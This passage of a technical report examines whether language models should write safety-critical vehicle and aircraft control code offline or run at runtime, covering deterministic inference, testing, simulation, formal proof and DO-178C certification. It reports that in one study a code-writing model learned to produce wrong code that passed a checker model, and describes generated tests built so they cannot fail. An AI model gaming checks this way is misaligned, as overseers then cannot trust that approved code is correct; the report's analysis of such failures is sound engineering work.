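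| LLM-42 when one request in 11 needs it | 911 tokens per second, down from 931 | Gond and colleagues |
| Batch-invariant kernels, one step for 32 requests | 88.4 ms, up from 19.4 ms | Zhao and colleagues |
| CoRun, the same step | 32.6 ms, up from 19.4 ms | Zhao and colleagues |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM in November 2026 | 1.67–10.3 times the normal time per token | Xin and colleagues |
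| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the normal time per token | Xin and colleagues |

The rows cannot be ranked because the models, hardware and loads differ, but they show that the overhead of making output repeatable has fallen a long way in a little over a year. Repeatability is also useful for ordinary questions. Xin and colleagues gave standard SGLang 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, and load alone changed the final answer to 33 of them.

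A car that runs the model on its own computer could avoid most of this slowdown, because no other customer's requests share its batch. If every input has the same size and the software always handles it the same way, standard kernels should add the numbers in the same order each time. Engineers would still have to check this on the actual machine. For example, some software times several kernels and keeps the fastest, so a restart could change the choice unless the developers store it.

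Engineers also need a plan for inputs that the fixed settings do not cover. The engines from Xin and colleagues and from Qin and colleagues will not run a kernel outside the approved set. On a chat server the request then fails, but in a moving car a backup controller has to take over at once.

Another possibility is to train the model so that near-ties become rarer. In their November 2026 study, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training objective:

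penalty = max(0, *m* − (best score − second-best score))

The penalty is zero once the best token leads by at least *m*, which they set to twice the largest rounding disturbance they normally measured. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty reduced flipped tokens by 35%, from 197 to 128. The share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on *m*.

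The training made flips less frequent, but the remaining flips occurred at gaps just as large as before, so the worst case was no safer. It also helped only on the type of text used in training, and the researchers trained only models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. For a safety-critical controller, a guarantee from fixed kernels is worth much more than this training. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic eliminated all flips in the researchers' test but took about twice the memory and computation. The higher precision makes rounding differences much smaller, but the order of addition can still vary.

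A repeatability test can miss the effect of batch size if it covers only some text lengths. In the same study, changing the batch size never altered the gap between the two best scores for texts of 512 tokens, but it altered 53.5% of the gaps for texts of 384 tokens in batches of eight.

Each of these guarantees applies to one configuration. Zhao and colleagues exclude other chips, kernel versions and number formats from theirs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can change a model's answers, even at temperature zero. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents kernels that produce the same bits however many processors share the model, but a new type of chip can still change those bits. A carmaker that switches chips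 during production should treat the cars built before and after the switch as running different controllers.

### Repeatable but still unpredictable

Repeatability guarantees the same answer only to the same input, and a car's camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice. Engineers therefore also need to know how the controller behaves between the situations they tested. They can calculate this for the cruise rule, where a 10-centimetre change in spacing changes the command by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 m/s² at any speed or distance. Nobody has a comparable limit for a large language model.

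Kelly and colleagues tested how well success on one question carries over to very similar ones. They wrote 136 groups of four questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The four questions in a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

The strictest score is the chance that a model is right on four tries at all four questions in a group. For one question with *c* correct answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen answers are all correct is

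C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the group's score. If a model makes a single mistake in its 24 answers, the question with the mistake scores 5 / 15, so the whole group scores only one third.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on this stricter score. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Deterministic inference could remove only the variation between tries. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, deterministic inference makes it either always right or always wrong on that question.

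The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was close to repeatable. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly in at least one of four tries, and 97.5% in all four. But it scored only 92.4% on whole groups, so nearly all its remaining failures were consistent mistakes on particular versions of a question.

Testing one version of a question also revealed little about the others. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four versions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Overall, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, often by misjudging a position, direction or path, which is a concern for a model that has to steer by camera.

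These figures show that a model can score highly and give repeatable answers yet still fail on inputs that look almost identical to ones it handles well. They do not estimate how often a model would fail on the road, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that earlier models had got wrong and used the providers' default sampling settings. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions (one from each group) correctly.

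A written program can have the same weakness, like the steel-rolling program that got stuck over 0.000015 mm. But once engineers have found one faulty comparison, they can search a short program for others like it. They cannot search a model's billions of weights this way, so with a runtime model they have to rely more on testing, a shield or a trusted backup.

### Choosing one program and freezing it

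When a model writes the code offline, its output varies during development, where variation does much less harm. The variation can even help, because developers can generate several programs and keep the best, as Choi and colleagues did for their humanoid robot.

The developers then compile the chosen program and calculate its hash, a short value that depends on every bit of the file. Before running the program, the car calculates the hash again and compares it with the approved value. If even one bit has changed, the two will almost certainly differ. A match confirms that the car has the program the developers tested, but not that the program is correct.

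A carmaker can freeze and hash a runtime model's weights in the same way. But the model's commands also depend on the kernels, the chip and the rest of the software, so the carmaker has to freeze these too to get identical outputs.

Freezing only the prompt would not preserve the program. Hydari and Iqbal note that a coding agent given the same problem twice may inspect different files, write different tests or design the fix differently. If the developers later ask the model to rewrite the whole controller to add an input for rain, its behaviour on dry roads may also change. It is safer to have the model edit the approved program, so that engineers can see exactly which lines changed, and then to repeat the tests. Deterministic inference would let the model produce the same program again, but only from the same prompt and while the developers keep the old model and a machine that runs it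 identically.

Even a frozen program can give different outputs from the same recorded measurements. One cause is threads, parts of a program that run at the same time. Suppose the car travels at 25 m/s, 45 metres behind another whose speed has just fallen from 23 to 22.75 m/s. One thread stores the new speed while another calculates the command. The calculation returns −1.2 m/s² if it reads the old speed and −1.275 m/s² if it reads the new one. A timing difference of a few microseconds may determine which speed it reads. Developers can prevent this by copying all the measurements at the start of each control period and calculating only from the copy.

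Timing can also affect the result directly. A route planner that searches until its time runs out will find a better route when the processor is less busy. Searching for a fixed number of steps gives the same result every time, provided the steps always fit within the control period. A controller that measures the time since its last command should take that time from the recording during a replay, not from the computer's clock.

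Floating-point arithmetic can also make an ordinary program give slightly different results when the same source code is recompiled. With some settings, a compiler may reorder additions or combine a multiplication and an addition so that the computer rounds once instead of twice. In the cruise rule, this would change the braking too little for anyone to feel, but near a threshold it could make the program take a different branch. Developers should therefore freeze the compiler, its settings and the compiled file along with the source code.

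## Whether checks before deployment catch the faults in generated code

Code fixed before deployment keeps any mistakes it contains, so developers have to find them first. Kirchner and Knoll ran quick checks on their generated cruise controller, such as compilation and unit tests, before the simulated drives. A carmaker would also measure how thoroughly the tests exercised the code, test it on the car's own computer, and perhaps prove some of its properties mathematically. These checks catch different kinds of fault, but they all depend on someone having correctly described what the code should do.

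### Compilation and coding rules

A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor. It rejects code that breaks the language's grammar or mixes incompatible types of data, but it accepts a rule that makes a vehicle accelerate when it should brake.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generated programs compile but behave wrongly, using 301 tasks for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the factory computers. Each of eight models attempted every task directly and through adapted versions of three published multi-step methods. Of the 9,632 attempts, 84% compiled, but only 72% gave the right outputs throughout the tests. For GPT-5.5 writing directly, the figures were 97% and 84%. Across all models writing directly, the pass rate fell from 87% when the reference solution had at most 20 lines to 49% when it had more than 80.

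Coding rules ban constructs that a language allows but that often cause faults. In the cruise rule, for example, the speed difference *u* − *v* is −2 m/s when the car is catching up with the one ahead. If a C++ program stores that number in a 16-bit variable that cannot hold negative values, it becomes 65,534, and the cruise rule would then command the strongest acceleration the car allows. MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software, restricts such conversions, and an automatic checker can find them without running the program.

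In early 2025, five popular chatbots failed to follow these rules even when told to. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked each for fully compliant code to calculate checksums, short values used to detect corrupted data. A checker found 13 breaches in DeepSeek's code, 18 in ChatGPT's, 25 in Copilot's, 32 in Gemini's and 67 in Meta AI's. DeepSeek's code also did not build. The most common breach, found 44 times, was an automatic conversion between numbers that can be negative and numbers that cannot.

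The counts make the code look worse than it was. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 breaches came from one line of test data, and only one breach of a mandatory rule was in the checksum functions. ChatGPT corrected that one when Umer pointed it out. The comparison used one request per chatbot and models that are now old, so it doesn't show how current models perform. It does show why developers should run the checker instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt.

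These checks have no real equivalent for a runtime model. Engineers can compile and check the software that runs the model, but the model's behaviour depends on its weights, which a compiler treats as data. The closest substitute is to check each answer as it arrives, for instance to confirm that it is a number within the permitted range.

### Unit tests and repair

A unit test runs part of a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. A test of the cruise rule might supply a spacing of 45 metres and speeds of 25 and 23 m/s, and check that the resulting acceleration is −1.2 m/s². A pass shows that the program is right for those inputs.

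Many controllers also remember earlier inputs, so a test has to check the outputs in every cycle. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a program holds four bits. On each signal, the program should move every bit one place along and put a new bit in front. GPT-4o's program copied the new bit into the first place, then copied the first place into the second, and so on. When the bits were 1111 and the new bit was 0, the result should have been 0111, but the program produced 0000. Two cycles later a reset cleared the bits, and the outputs were right again.

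A test that checked only the final outputs would have missed this fault, as well as 98 of the 157 behavioural failures that Chen and colleagues examined. Checking every fifth cycle would have missed 34. On a real machine, the wrong outputs would already have reached the motors.

Developers can also use tests to guide generation. Tripathi and colleagues wrote tests for a language model's programs, which steer a simulated two-wheeled robot across a map. Some tests checked single functions, and others ran complete drives in which the robot had to get within 20 pixels of its goal in 2,500 steps without a collision. If a program failed, a second model received the failure report and edited the code once. If the edited code also failed, the second model added rules to the prompt, and the first model wrote a new program. The researchers gave each model five runs of up to 20 rounds.

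| Model writing the code | Runs that succeeded in the first round | Share of candidates that passed every test | Round by which all five runs had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 45% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 45% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 33% | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 25% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 14% | 15 |

Each run continued until a program passed, so the low pass rates mostly reflect how many candidates the models needed. A rate of 45% fits 5 passes among 11 candidates, and 14% fits 5 among 36.

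In one GPT-5.2 run, the first program hit nothing but never came closer than 102.5 pixels to the goal. The edited version came no closer than 199.9 pixels. The second model then added rules to the prompt, including one that made the robot try to free itself after 25 steps without progress. The next program still failed two code checks, because it used a banned library and a banned way of raising errors, but one more edit fixed both.

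Repairing code until it passes the tests also makes a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct, because a repair may satisfy the tests without fixing the underlying fault. The obstacles in this experiment never moved, so a program that succeeded might still fail among moving ones. Kirchner and Knoll withheld the details of failed unit tests from the model to keep it from fitting its code to them. A stronger safeguard is a final set of tests that the developers never use for repairs.

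Engineers can run the same tests on a model that decides at run time, but a pass is weaker evidence about similar inputs than it is for generated code because, as shown earlier, models can answer nearly identical questions inconsistently.

### Simulation

In a simulation, each command changes the car's position and speed, which changes the program's next input. Simulation can therefore reveal faults that don't show in any single output, such as when a car brakes correctly at each moment but repeatedly closes in on the car ahead and falls back.

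Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, ran such a trial at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars. Six models each wrote 20 programs for adaptive cruise control and 20 for evasive steering, which changes lanes when braking cannot prevent a crash. In five of the seven test scenarios, another car cut in and braked at once. In three of these it was 0.4 seconds ahead, less than the 0.75 seconds a skilled driver needs to react. In the other two, a further vehicle blocked the escape lane. The last two scenarios tested whether the program changed lanes without a reason. Each faulty program got one correction, based on a plain-language report of the simulation.

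GPT-4 did best. Six of its 20 cruise control programs passed initially, and five more passed after correction. Only one of its evasive steering programs passed initially, and one more passed after correction. The five open models produced four working cruise control programs in total and none for evasive steering. The researchers considered evasive steering the better test because public code for cruise control is plentiful and the models may have learned from it.

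Corrections often made the code worse. Of 20 corrections to GPT-4's steering programs, three produced code that would not run and three produced code that crashed in some scenarios. Only five of the other 14 passed more tests than before. The system kept the best version, so a bad correction only wasted time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its success rates are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

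Newer models still have trouble when several machines must work together. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulated factory equipment for 100 tasks, most with several starting states or device speeds. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of cases on the easy tasks and 25% on the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment.

In a typical fault, the program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises a lift, when it should wait for the sensor that confirms the grip. If the gripper is slow but still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the part. A test of the program's outputs alone could miss this fault because the commands come in the right order.

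Kim and colleagues recorded safety violations separately from task completion, because a program can finish its task and still break a safety rule. On hard tasks that involved moving equipment into position, 65% of the simulated runs of GPT-5.5's programs broke at least one safety rule. Four multi-step methods that used GPT-5.5 and included their own checks did not consistently improve on asking the model once.

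The researchers tested the simulator on 542 programs they had deliberately written with faults, and it detected the intended fault in all of them. But they have not compared the simulated devices with real equipment, and the simulator leaves out contact forces, so it would not detect a gripper crushing the part.

A runtime model can go through the same simulations as a written program, provided the simulated traffic keeps moving while the model computes.

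### Coverage and the limits of testing

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition can change the result on its own. If a program brakes when the gap is short and the radar reading is valid, three tests meet this requirement. One has both conditions true, one has only the first false, and one has only the second false.

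Coverage measures how much of the existing code has been tested, so even full coverage cannot reveal missing code. The Pong program described earlier had no line for a ball bouncing off a wall, and no coverage figure could have revealed that omission.

Suppose a model writes this rule for a car that can travel at up to 30 m/s (108 km/h):

if *d* < 2 × *v*, brake at 6 m/s² until the car stops

Here *d* is the distance to the vehicle ahead and *v* is the car's own speed. At 30 m/s, the rule's 2-second gap is 60 metres. The developers test the program behind a car also moving at 30 m/s. It does nothing at 70 metres and brakes at 59 metres. These two tests cover every line and both outcomes of the decision.

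The program also passes a harder test. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s and the program responds 0.05 seconds later, the gap shrinks by only 1.5 metres.

Now put a stationary obstacle in the road. The car needs

30 × 0.05 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 76.5 metres

to stop, but it starts braking at 60. It hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. Coverage was already complete without a test for this case.

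More driving might eventually expose such a fault, but testing alone cannot show that dangerous failures are extremely rare. If failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

exp(−λ × *T*)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the developers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%. That gives

*T* = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

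A common target for the most serious failures in airliners is fewer than one per billion hours, or λ = 10⁻⁹. Testing to that target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would need more than 340 years. If the developers change the program, they have to restart the test unless they can show that the earlier hours still count.

Simulation can supply the hours. A million simulated cars running at ten times normal speed would accumulate 3 billion hours in under two weeks. But those hours count as evidence of meeting the target only if rare dangers occur as often in the simulator as on real roads and the simulator models the physics accurately.

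The same arithmetic applies to a runtime model, whose developers have fewer alternatives to testing. Line coverage does not help them either, because the network runs largely the same code whether the road is empty or a child is standing in it. They can measure how many kinds of road, weather and traffic their tests include, but only among the kinds they thought to list.

### Proving a program correct

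For a short program, a solver can examine all the allowed inputs at once. The developers write down their assumptions and the property they want, and the solver looks for values that satisfy the assumptions but break the property. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the property.

For the braking rule, let *u* be the speed of whatever is ahead. Assume that both speeds lie between 0 and 30 m/s, that both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², and that the car starts braking 0.05 seconds after the gap reaches 2 × *v*. It hits the vehicle ahead if

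0.05 × *v* + *v*² / 12 > 2 × *v* + *u*² / 12

The left side is the distance the car needs to stop. The right side is the starting gap plus the distance the vehicle ahead covers while it stops. A solver can return *v* = 30 and *u* = 0, which gives 76.5 > 60, and so find the case of a stationary obstacle even though no developer wrote a test for it.

With *u* = 0, the inequality holds whenever *v* is above 23.4 m/s, or 84 km/h. A test at town speed with a stationary obstacle would therefore have passed. The developers can repair the rule by changing the distance at which braking starts to 0.05 × *v* + *v*² / 12 + 5 metres, which leaves 5 metres to spare. The solver then finds no failure under the same assumptions.

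But suppose the specification covers only vehicles moving at 15 m/s or more, because its author was thinking of flowing motorway traffic. For the original rule at 30 m/s, the right side of the inequality is then at least 60 + 225 / 12 = 78.75 metres, which is more than 76.5. The rule is also safe at lower speeds under this specification. The solver therefore finds no failure, and the tool reports that the faulty rule meets its specification. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover stationary obstacles, which the car still hits.

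Tools for real programs work on the source code, and *AutoICE* (2025) describes how Frama-C does this for C. Developers write the specification as annotations beside the code, Frama-C turns both into logical goals, and automatic provers try to prove each goal. The code counts as verified only if they prove every one. If a prover runs out of time, the code may still be correct, but the developers may have to simplify it or add detail to the specification.

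Models can now write much of what these tools need. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code that a tool could verify. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. On pure Dafny verification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compared the same three languages on matching specifications and also found Dafny the most practical, because its tools automate more of the proof.

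The tool rejects failed attempts, so a success rate of 82% here does not mean that 18% of the finished programs are faulty. The developers can ask again or write the code themselves. If the specification is right, the failures only create extra work.

But the problems in such tests are often small. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), existing Dafny benchmarks have mostly used textbook problems whose descriptions rarely exceed 50 words, and the programs in two of these benchmarks average 19 lines. The braking rule is well within that range, but the results are weak evidence about a complete driver-assistance system.

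Industrial controllers are a closer comparison. Tu and colleagues, whose system KUKA uses, tested it on 117 PLC tasks with seven models. They then used a separate tool to try to prove that the programs had properties engineers had derived from the requirements. Nearly all the programs compiled, but on average 72.6% passed this test, and GPT-5.5 reached 82.1%.

A pass required proof of only 80% of a task's properties. That would be far too lenient for a car, since an unproved property might be the one that stops the brakes from releasing. The figures are also too harsh in one way, because they count an undecided property as a failure. In a larger collection of the system's programs, the tool could not decide any of the 174 properties of programs that used timers, which is a serious gap because timers are very common in factory control.

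The properties also contained mistakes. PLC engineers found defects in the properties for 43 of the 117 tasks before the trial, and the researchers eventually revised 53 tasks. Some properties had wrong constants, some contradicted each other, and some were true of any program. The tool reports a proof of this last kind of property like any other success, although it gives no evidence that the program is correct.

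No one can yet prove comparable properties of a large language model's own decisions. Engineers can instead prove properties of the shield or trusted controller around a runtime model, but those proofs have the same weakness if the engineers forget stationary obstacles.

### Letting a solver build the controller

In symbolic control, engineers write a formal description of the machine and its task, and a solver constructs a controller that is correct for that description, so nobody has to prove a finished program correct. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, the language model writes only the task part of the description, such as the starting point, the target and the obstacles.

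The solver works in several steps:

1. It divides the machine's possible positions and headings into small cells and picks a limited set of commands.
2. For each cell and command, it calculates every cell the machine could end up in, starting from anywhere in the first cell. If in doubt, it includes too many.
3. It works backwards from the target. A cell becomes safe when some command leads only to the target or to cells that are already safe, without touching an obstacle.
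4. It stores that command for the cell and repeats the search until no more cells become safe.

Suppose driving forward from cell B could end in cell A or in an obstacle, while turning left always ends in A. If the solver has already marked A as safe, it stores "turn left" for B. While the machine runs, the controller only finds the machine's current cell and issues the stored command.

The method requires much more computation as the number of measurements grows. If each measurement is divided into 100 intervals, three measurements give a million cells and six give a trillion.

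The researchers tested the approach with GPT-4o on 20 environments, such as a warehouse with shelves, each described in three ways. The vehicle was a simple model of a bicycle. When GPT-4o planned the route itself, it got 7 of the 60 instructions right. When it wrote the formal problem for the solver, it got 34 right. Having a second copy of the model compare the formal problem with the original description raised the number right to 39 and blocked most of the remaining errors before the vehicle moved.

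In one failure, the model described the obstacles wrongly, so the solver built a controller that was correct for the obstacles in the formal problem but not for the real ones. The braking proof has the same weakness, but here a person can catch the error fairly easily by plotting the obstacles from the formal problem on a map.

Longer exchanges between the two copies did not help. The model writing the code sometimes learned to produce wrong code that looked valid to the checker, so the researchers allowed at most two rounds of feedback. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes, but any model that sees the same check repeatedly can learn to pass it with wrong code.

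### Tests on the target hardware

Proofs and simulations rely on assumptions about the machine, so engineers also test the compiled program on the computer that will run it. They usually first connect that computer to a simulated car, which sends it artificial radar signals and receives its brake commands. Later they drive a real car on a test track.

These tests can expose a compiler fault, a number format that behaves differently on the car's processor, or a task that waits too long behind other programs. They also replace assumptions with measurements. The repaired braking rule assumes a delay of 0.05 seconds and starts braking at 81.5 metres when the car travels at 30 m/s. If the real brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond, the car needs 30 × 0.3 + 75 = 84 metres, so it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 20 km/h even though the proof is valid. On a wet road where it can brake at only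 3 m/s², it would need 159 metres.

Hardware tests are slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers can run relatively few of them. The tests also cannot establish the code's longest possible running time, which needs the separate analysis described earlier. They are still essential because a simulator can miss faults like the one that stopped the humanoid robot's hand short of the button.

This check also works well for a model that decides at run time, and the Toyota trial in the car park was a simple example. Engineers would have to repeat the tests after changing the chip or the software that runs the model.

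### The objections to model-written code

Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) warn in *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* that language models often invent things that seem believable at first glance, and conclude that using their output without verification is almost impossible. The methods they survey usually keep a human expert in the process, but a misleading comment, like the one in the Pong program, can steer that expert away from a fault.

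Supporters reply that how convincing code looks does not affect a compiler or a solver. In November 2026 the company AdaCore published an article headed "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code." AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* proposes combining generation with formal proof in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification, rather than abandoning it. AdaCore sells these tools and so has a commercial interest in the proposal, but the argument is sound for any correctly specified property.

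A harder objection is that a model that writes both the code and its checks can make the same mistake in both. Kim and colleagues found a program that passed every property its own system had generated but never finished its task. The program was supposed to release a part onto a receiver, but it first waited for the receiver to confirm receipt, which the receiver could do only after the release. The generated properties contained the same misunderstanding, so checking the program against them did not reveal the fault.

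Chen and colleagues measured the quality of such tests in a small trial with 24 tasks and eight models. Each model wrote its tests before the code, in a separate conversation. Of the 138 sets of tests that ran properly, 63 rejected at least one output of a program known to be correct. The researchers then inserted small faults into correct programs, for example by changing a comparison. Tests that had accepted the correct program caught the fault in 99 of 135 cases. Of all 192 attempts at writing tests, only 43 produced a set that caught at least one inserted fault.

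Tests written by the same model as the code can still help developers choose between drafts. Across 2,408 combinations of task and model, using them to pick among five repaired programs turned 49 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. Six sets of tests also included an input that the benchmark's own tests had missed, on which a reference program never finished. Tests from the same model are a reasonable way to discard bad drafts but poor evidence for approving a final program. For approval, someone who has not seen the code should write the tests and properties from the original requirements.

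Reviewers may also trust the code too much. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) warns against over-relying on language models in safety-critical engineering, and also against rejecting them without good reason. Nouri and colleagues asked experts at two carmakers whether they agreed that generated code is hard to evaluate. Three who had reviewed such code disagreed and said it was easy to understand. Three experts agreed that reviewing and fixing it takes too much effort, though they found reviewing it no harder than reviewing code written by people.

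The interviews measured the experts' opinions, not how many faults they would have found. Readable code may even encourage reviewers to approve it quickly. Many of the experts' other points apply equally to human programmers, who also make plausible mistakes and misread requirements, and the experts recommended the same tests and reviews for both. But a model can produce far more code in an afternoon than a team can review in a week, so the case for using the same checks is convincing for a cruise rule of twenty lines and much weaker for a system of a million lines.

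These objections are reasons to check generated code independently, but they do not favour running the model in the car. A model can misread a situation just as plausibly at run time, when nobody has time to review its answer before the car acts.

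## What certifiers can accept

Aviation has the most detailed process for certifying safety-critical software. A program that a language model wrote before deployment can go through this process as ordinary software. If the model helps fly the aircraft, the certification authority has to approve the model too, and the existing rules were not designed for approving language models.

### How DO-178C works

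Most airborne software follows DO-178C, a standard from 2011 with an identical European edition called ED-12C. In its guidance document *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to meet the regulations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has closely matching guidance.

To certify software, engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst outcome sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet. For some of these objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

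| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition shown to affect the result |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

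Much of the work is linking requirements to code. If DO-178C applied to the cruise controller, a high-level requirement might be to follow a slower car at a 1.5-second gap plus the standstill spacing of 9.5 metres. A low-level requirement would give the acceleration formula and the braking limit. The developers would link that requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to tests, such as the earlier one where the correct command is −1.2 m/s². Every line of code must also trace back to a requirement.

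The developers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests ran. This measurement, called coverage, is a good way to find code that nobody asked for. Suppose a language model added an unrequested line that lengthens the gap to the vehicle ahead when the windscreen wipers are on. No requirement mentions wipers, so no test switches them on, and the measurement shows that the line never ran. The developers must then either delete the line or write a requirement for it and test it.

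None of these steps depends on who wrote the program. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, makes companies responsible for their products and the evidence for them "regardless of how those artifacts are created."

### When a tool needs qualification

Developers also rely on tools, such as compilers and coverage analysers. DO-178C requires them to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence required at each of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the software is and on whether the tool could put a fault into the aircraft, as a code generator could, or only miss an existing one, as a checking tool could.

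| Software level | Tool that produces airborne code | Checking tool whose results also justify dropping other work | Other checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Makers must develop a TQL-1 tool about as strictly as level A flight software. The expense can be worthwhile. The commercial product SCADE includes a qualified generator that turns control diagrams into C code, so its users can skip much of the checking that code would otherwise need. Developers usually leave compilers unqualified because they test the compiled program anyway.

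### Why a language model is hard to qualify

The makers of a conventional code generator can specify what code it should produce for each part of a diagram, then test whether it does. Nobody has such a specification for a language model. Its behaviour comes from training on a huge amount of text that an aircraft maker usually cannot inspect, and no one can link a particular weight to a requirement. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) adds that developers may be unable to estimate how often such a tool raises a false alarm or misses a fault. Charrier works for Wind River, which makes operating systems for aircraft.

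Variable output is another obstacle, because qualification relies on a tool behaving predictably. The methods for repeatable inference described earlier would help only partly, since a slightly reworded requirement could still produce a different, faulty program.

The evidence would also go out of date quickly. Under EASA's guidance, developers have to analyse the effects of a new tool version. A compiler's maker can list the functions that changed in an update, so users need to repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining a language model can change any part of its behaviour, so developers would have to gather most of the evidence again. They could keep an old version instead, but only if they had the weights or a provider willing to run it for as long as the aircraft needs software updates, which may be decades.

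Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs." Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells language-model tools for this kind of engineering, so the admission is somewhat more credible.

### Leaving the model unqualified

Developers can avoid the problem by treating the model's code as a draft of unknown quality and doing all the checking that DO-178C requires. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification." If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

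The conference paper's position agrees with what DO-178C already requires of conventional tools, so developers can use a model to generate code offline without waiting for new regulation. This is a large practical advantage over putting the model in the aircraft. However, the paper is not a binding rule, and its use of "may" leaves room for exceptions.

"Fully" rules out reviewing only a sample of the generated code, and "independently" rules out relying on tests that repeat the code's mistakes. Seres gives the example of a generated test for a function that converts a sensor reading to a temperature. The test gets its expected answer by calling the same function, so it can never fail. Seres also recommends recording which material a model generated and whether someone has reviewed it, so that an unchecked draft isn't later mistaken for an engineer's work. In its roadmap, the FAA planned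 a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI, even for writing documents.

The disadvantage of this route is that it does not reduce the checking. Suppose writing code takes 15% of the hours in a level A project. A model that wrote all of it instantly would save at most 15%, and less if reviewers needed longer to understand code that none of their colleagues had written. The 45% saving that Midea and KUKA reported came from factory projects, which do not have to meet DO-178C.

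Developers can save more work by qualifying the checker instead of the model. A proof tool is conventional software with fixed rules, and DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers meet some of DO-178C's objectives with formal proof. Even for level A software, such a tool needs only TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its results also justify dropping other work, whereas a code generator would need TQL-1. The model could then rewrite a function many times, and the same qualified tool would check every version. This is the best certification argument for offline generation, although it depends on people writing the right properties to prove.

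A language model can also help with the checking, but it needs qualification as a checking tool if the developers drop a required review because of it. The FAA's roadmap gives high priority to research into using language models for software development, testing and requirements tracing, partly because people also make mistakes in this work. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA has made trustworthy AI tools a separate strand of its work for 2024 to 2027. Charrier thinks a person has to stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

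Writing new code during a flight fits these rules badly. EASA's guidance calls for safeguards against accidentally enabling software loading during cruise, and it requires any part of a program that users can modify to meet the full software level assigned to that part. For a critical function, the developers would have to complete the reviews, tests and coverage analysis in the minute or so between the model writing the program and the aircraft using it.

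### Approving a model that runs in flight

Developers can apply DO-178C to the software that runs a neural network, which consists largely of multiplications and additions. According to the FAA, the chain of requirements breaks at the weights, because designers cannot derive the network's detailed behaviour from the aircraft's requirements or show that it covers them. Test coverage is also a poor measure, because a single test can exercise every neuron and so reach 100%, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The FAA's machine learning page, *Technical Discipline*, concludes that the safety case for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance."

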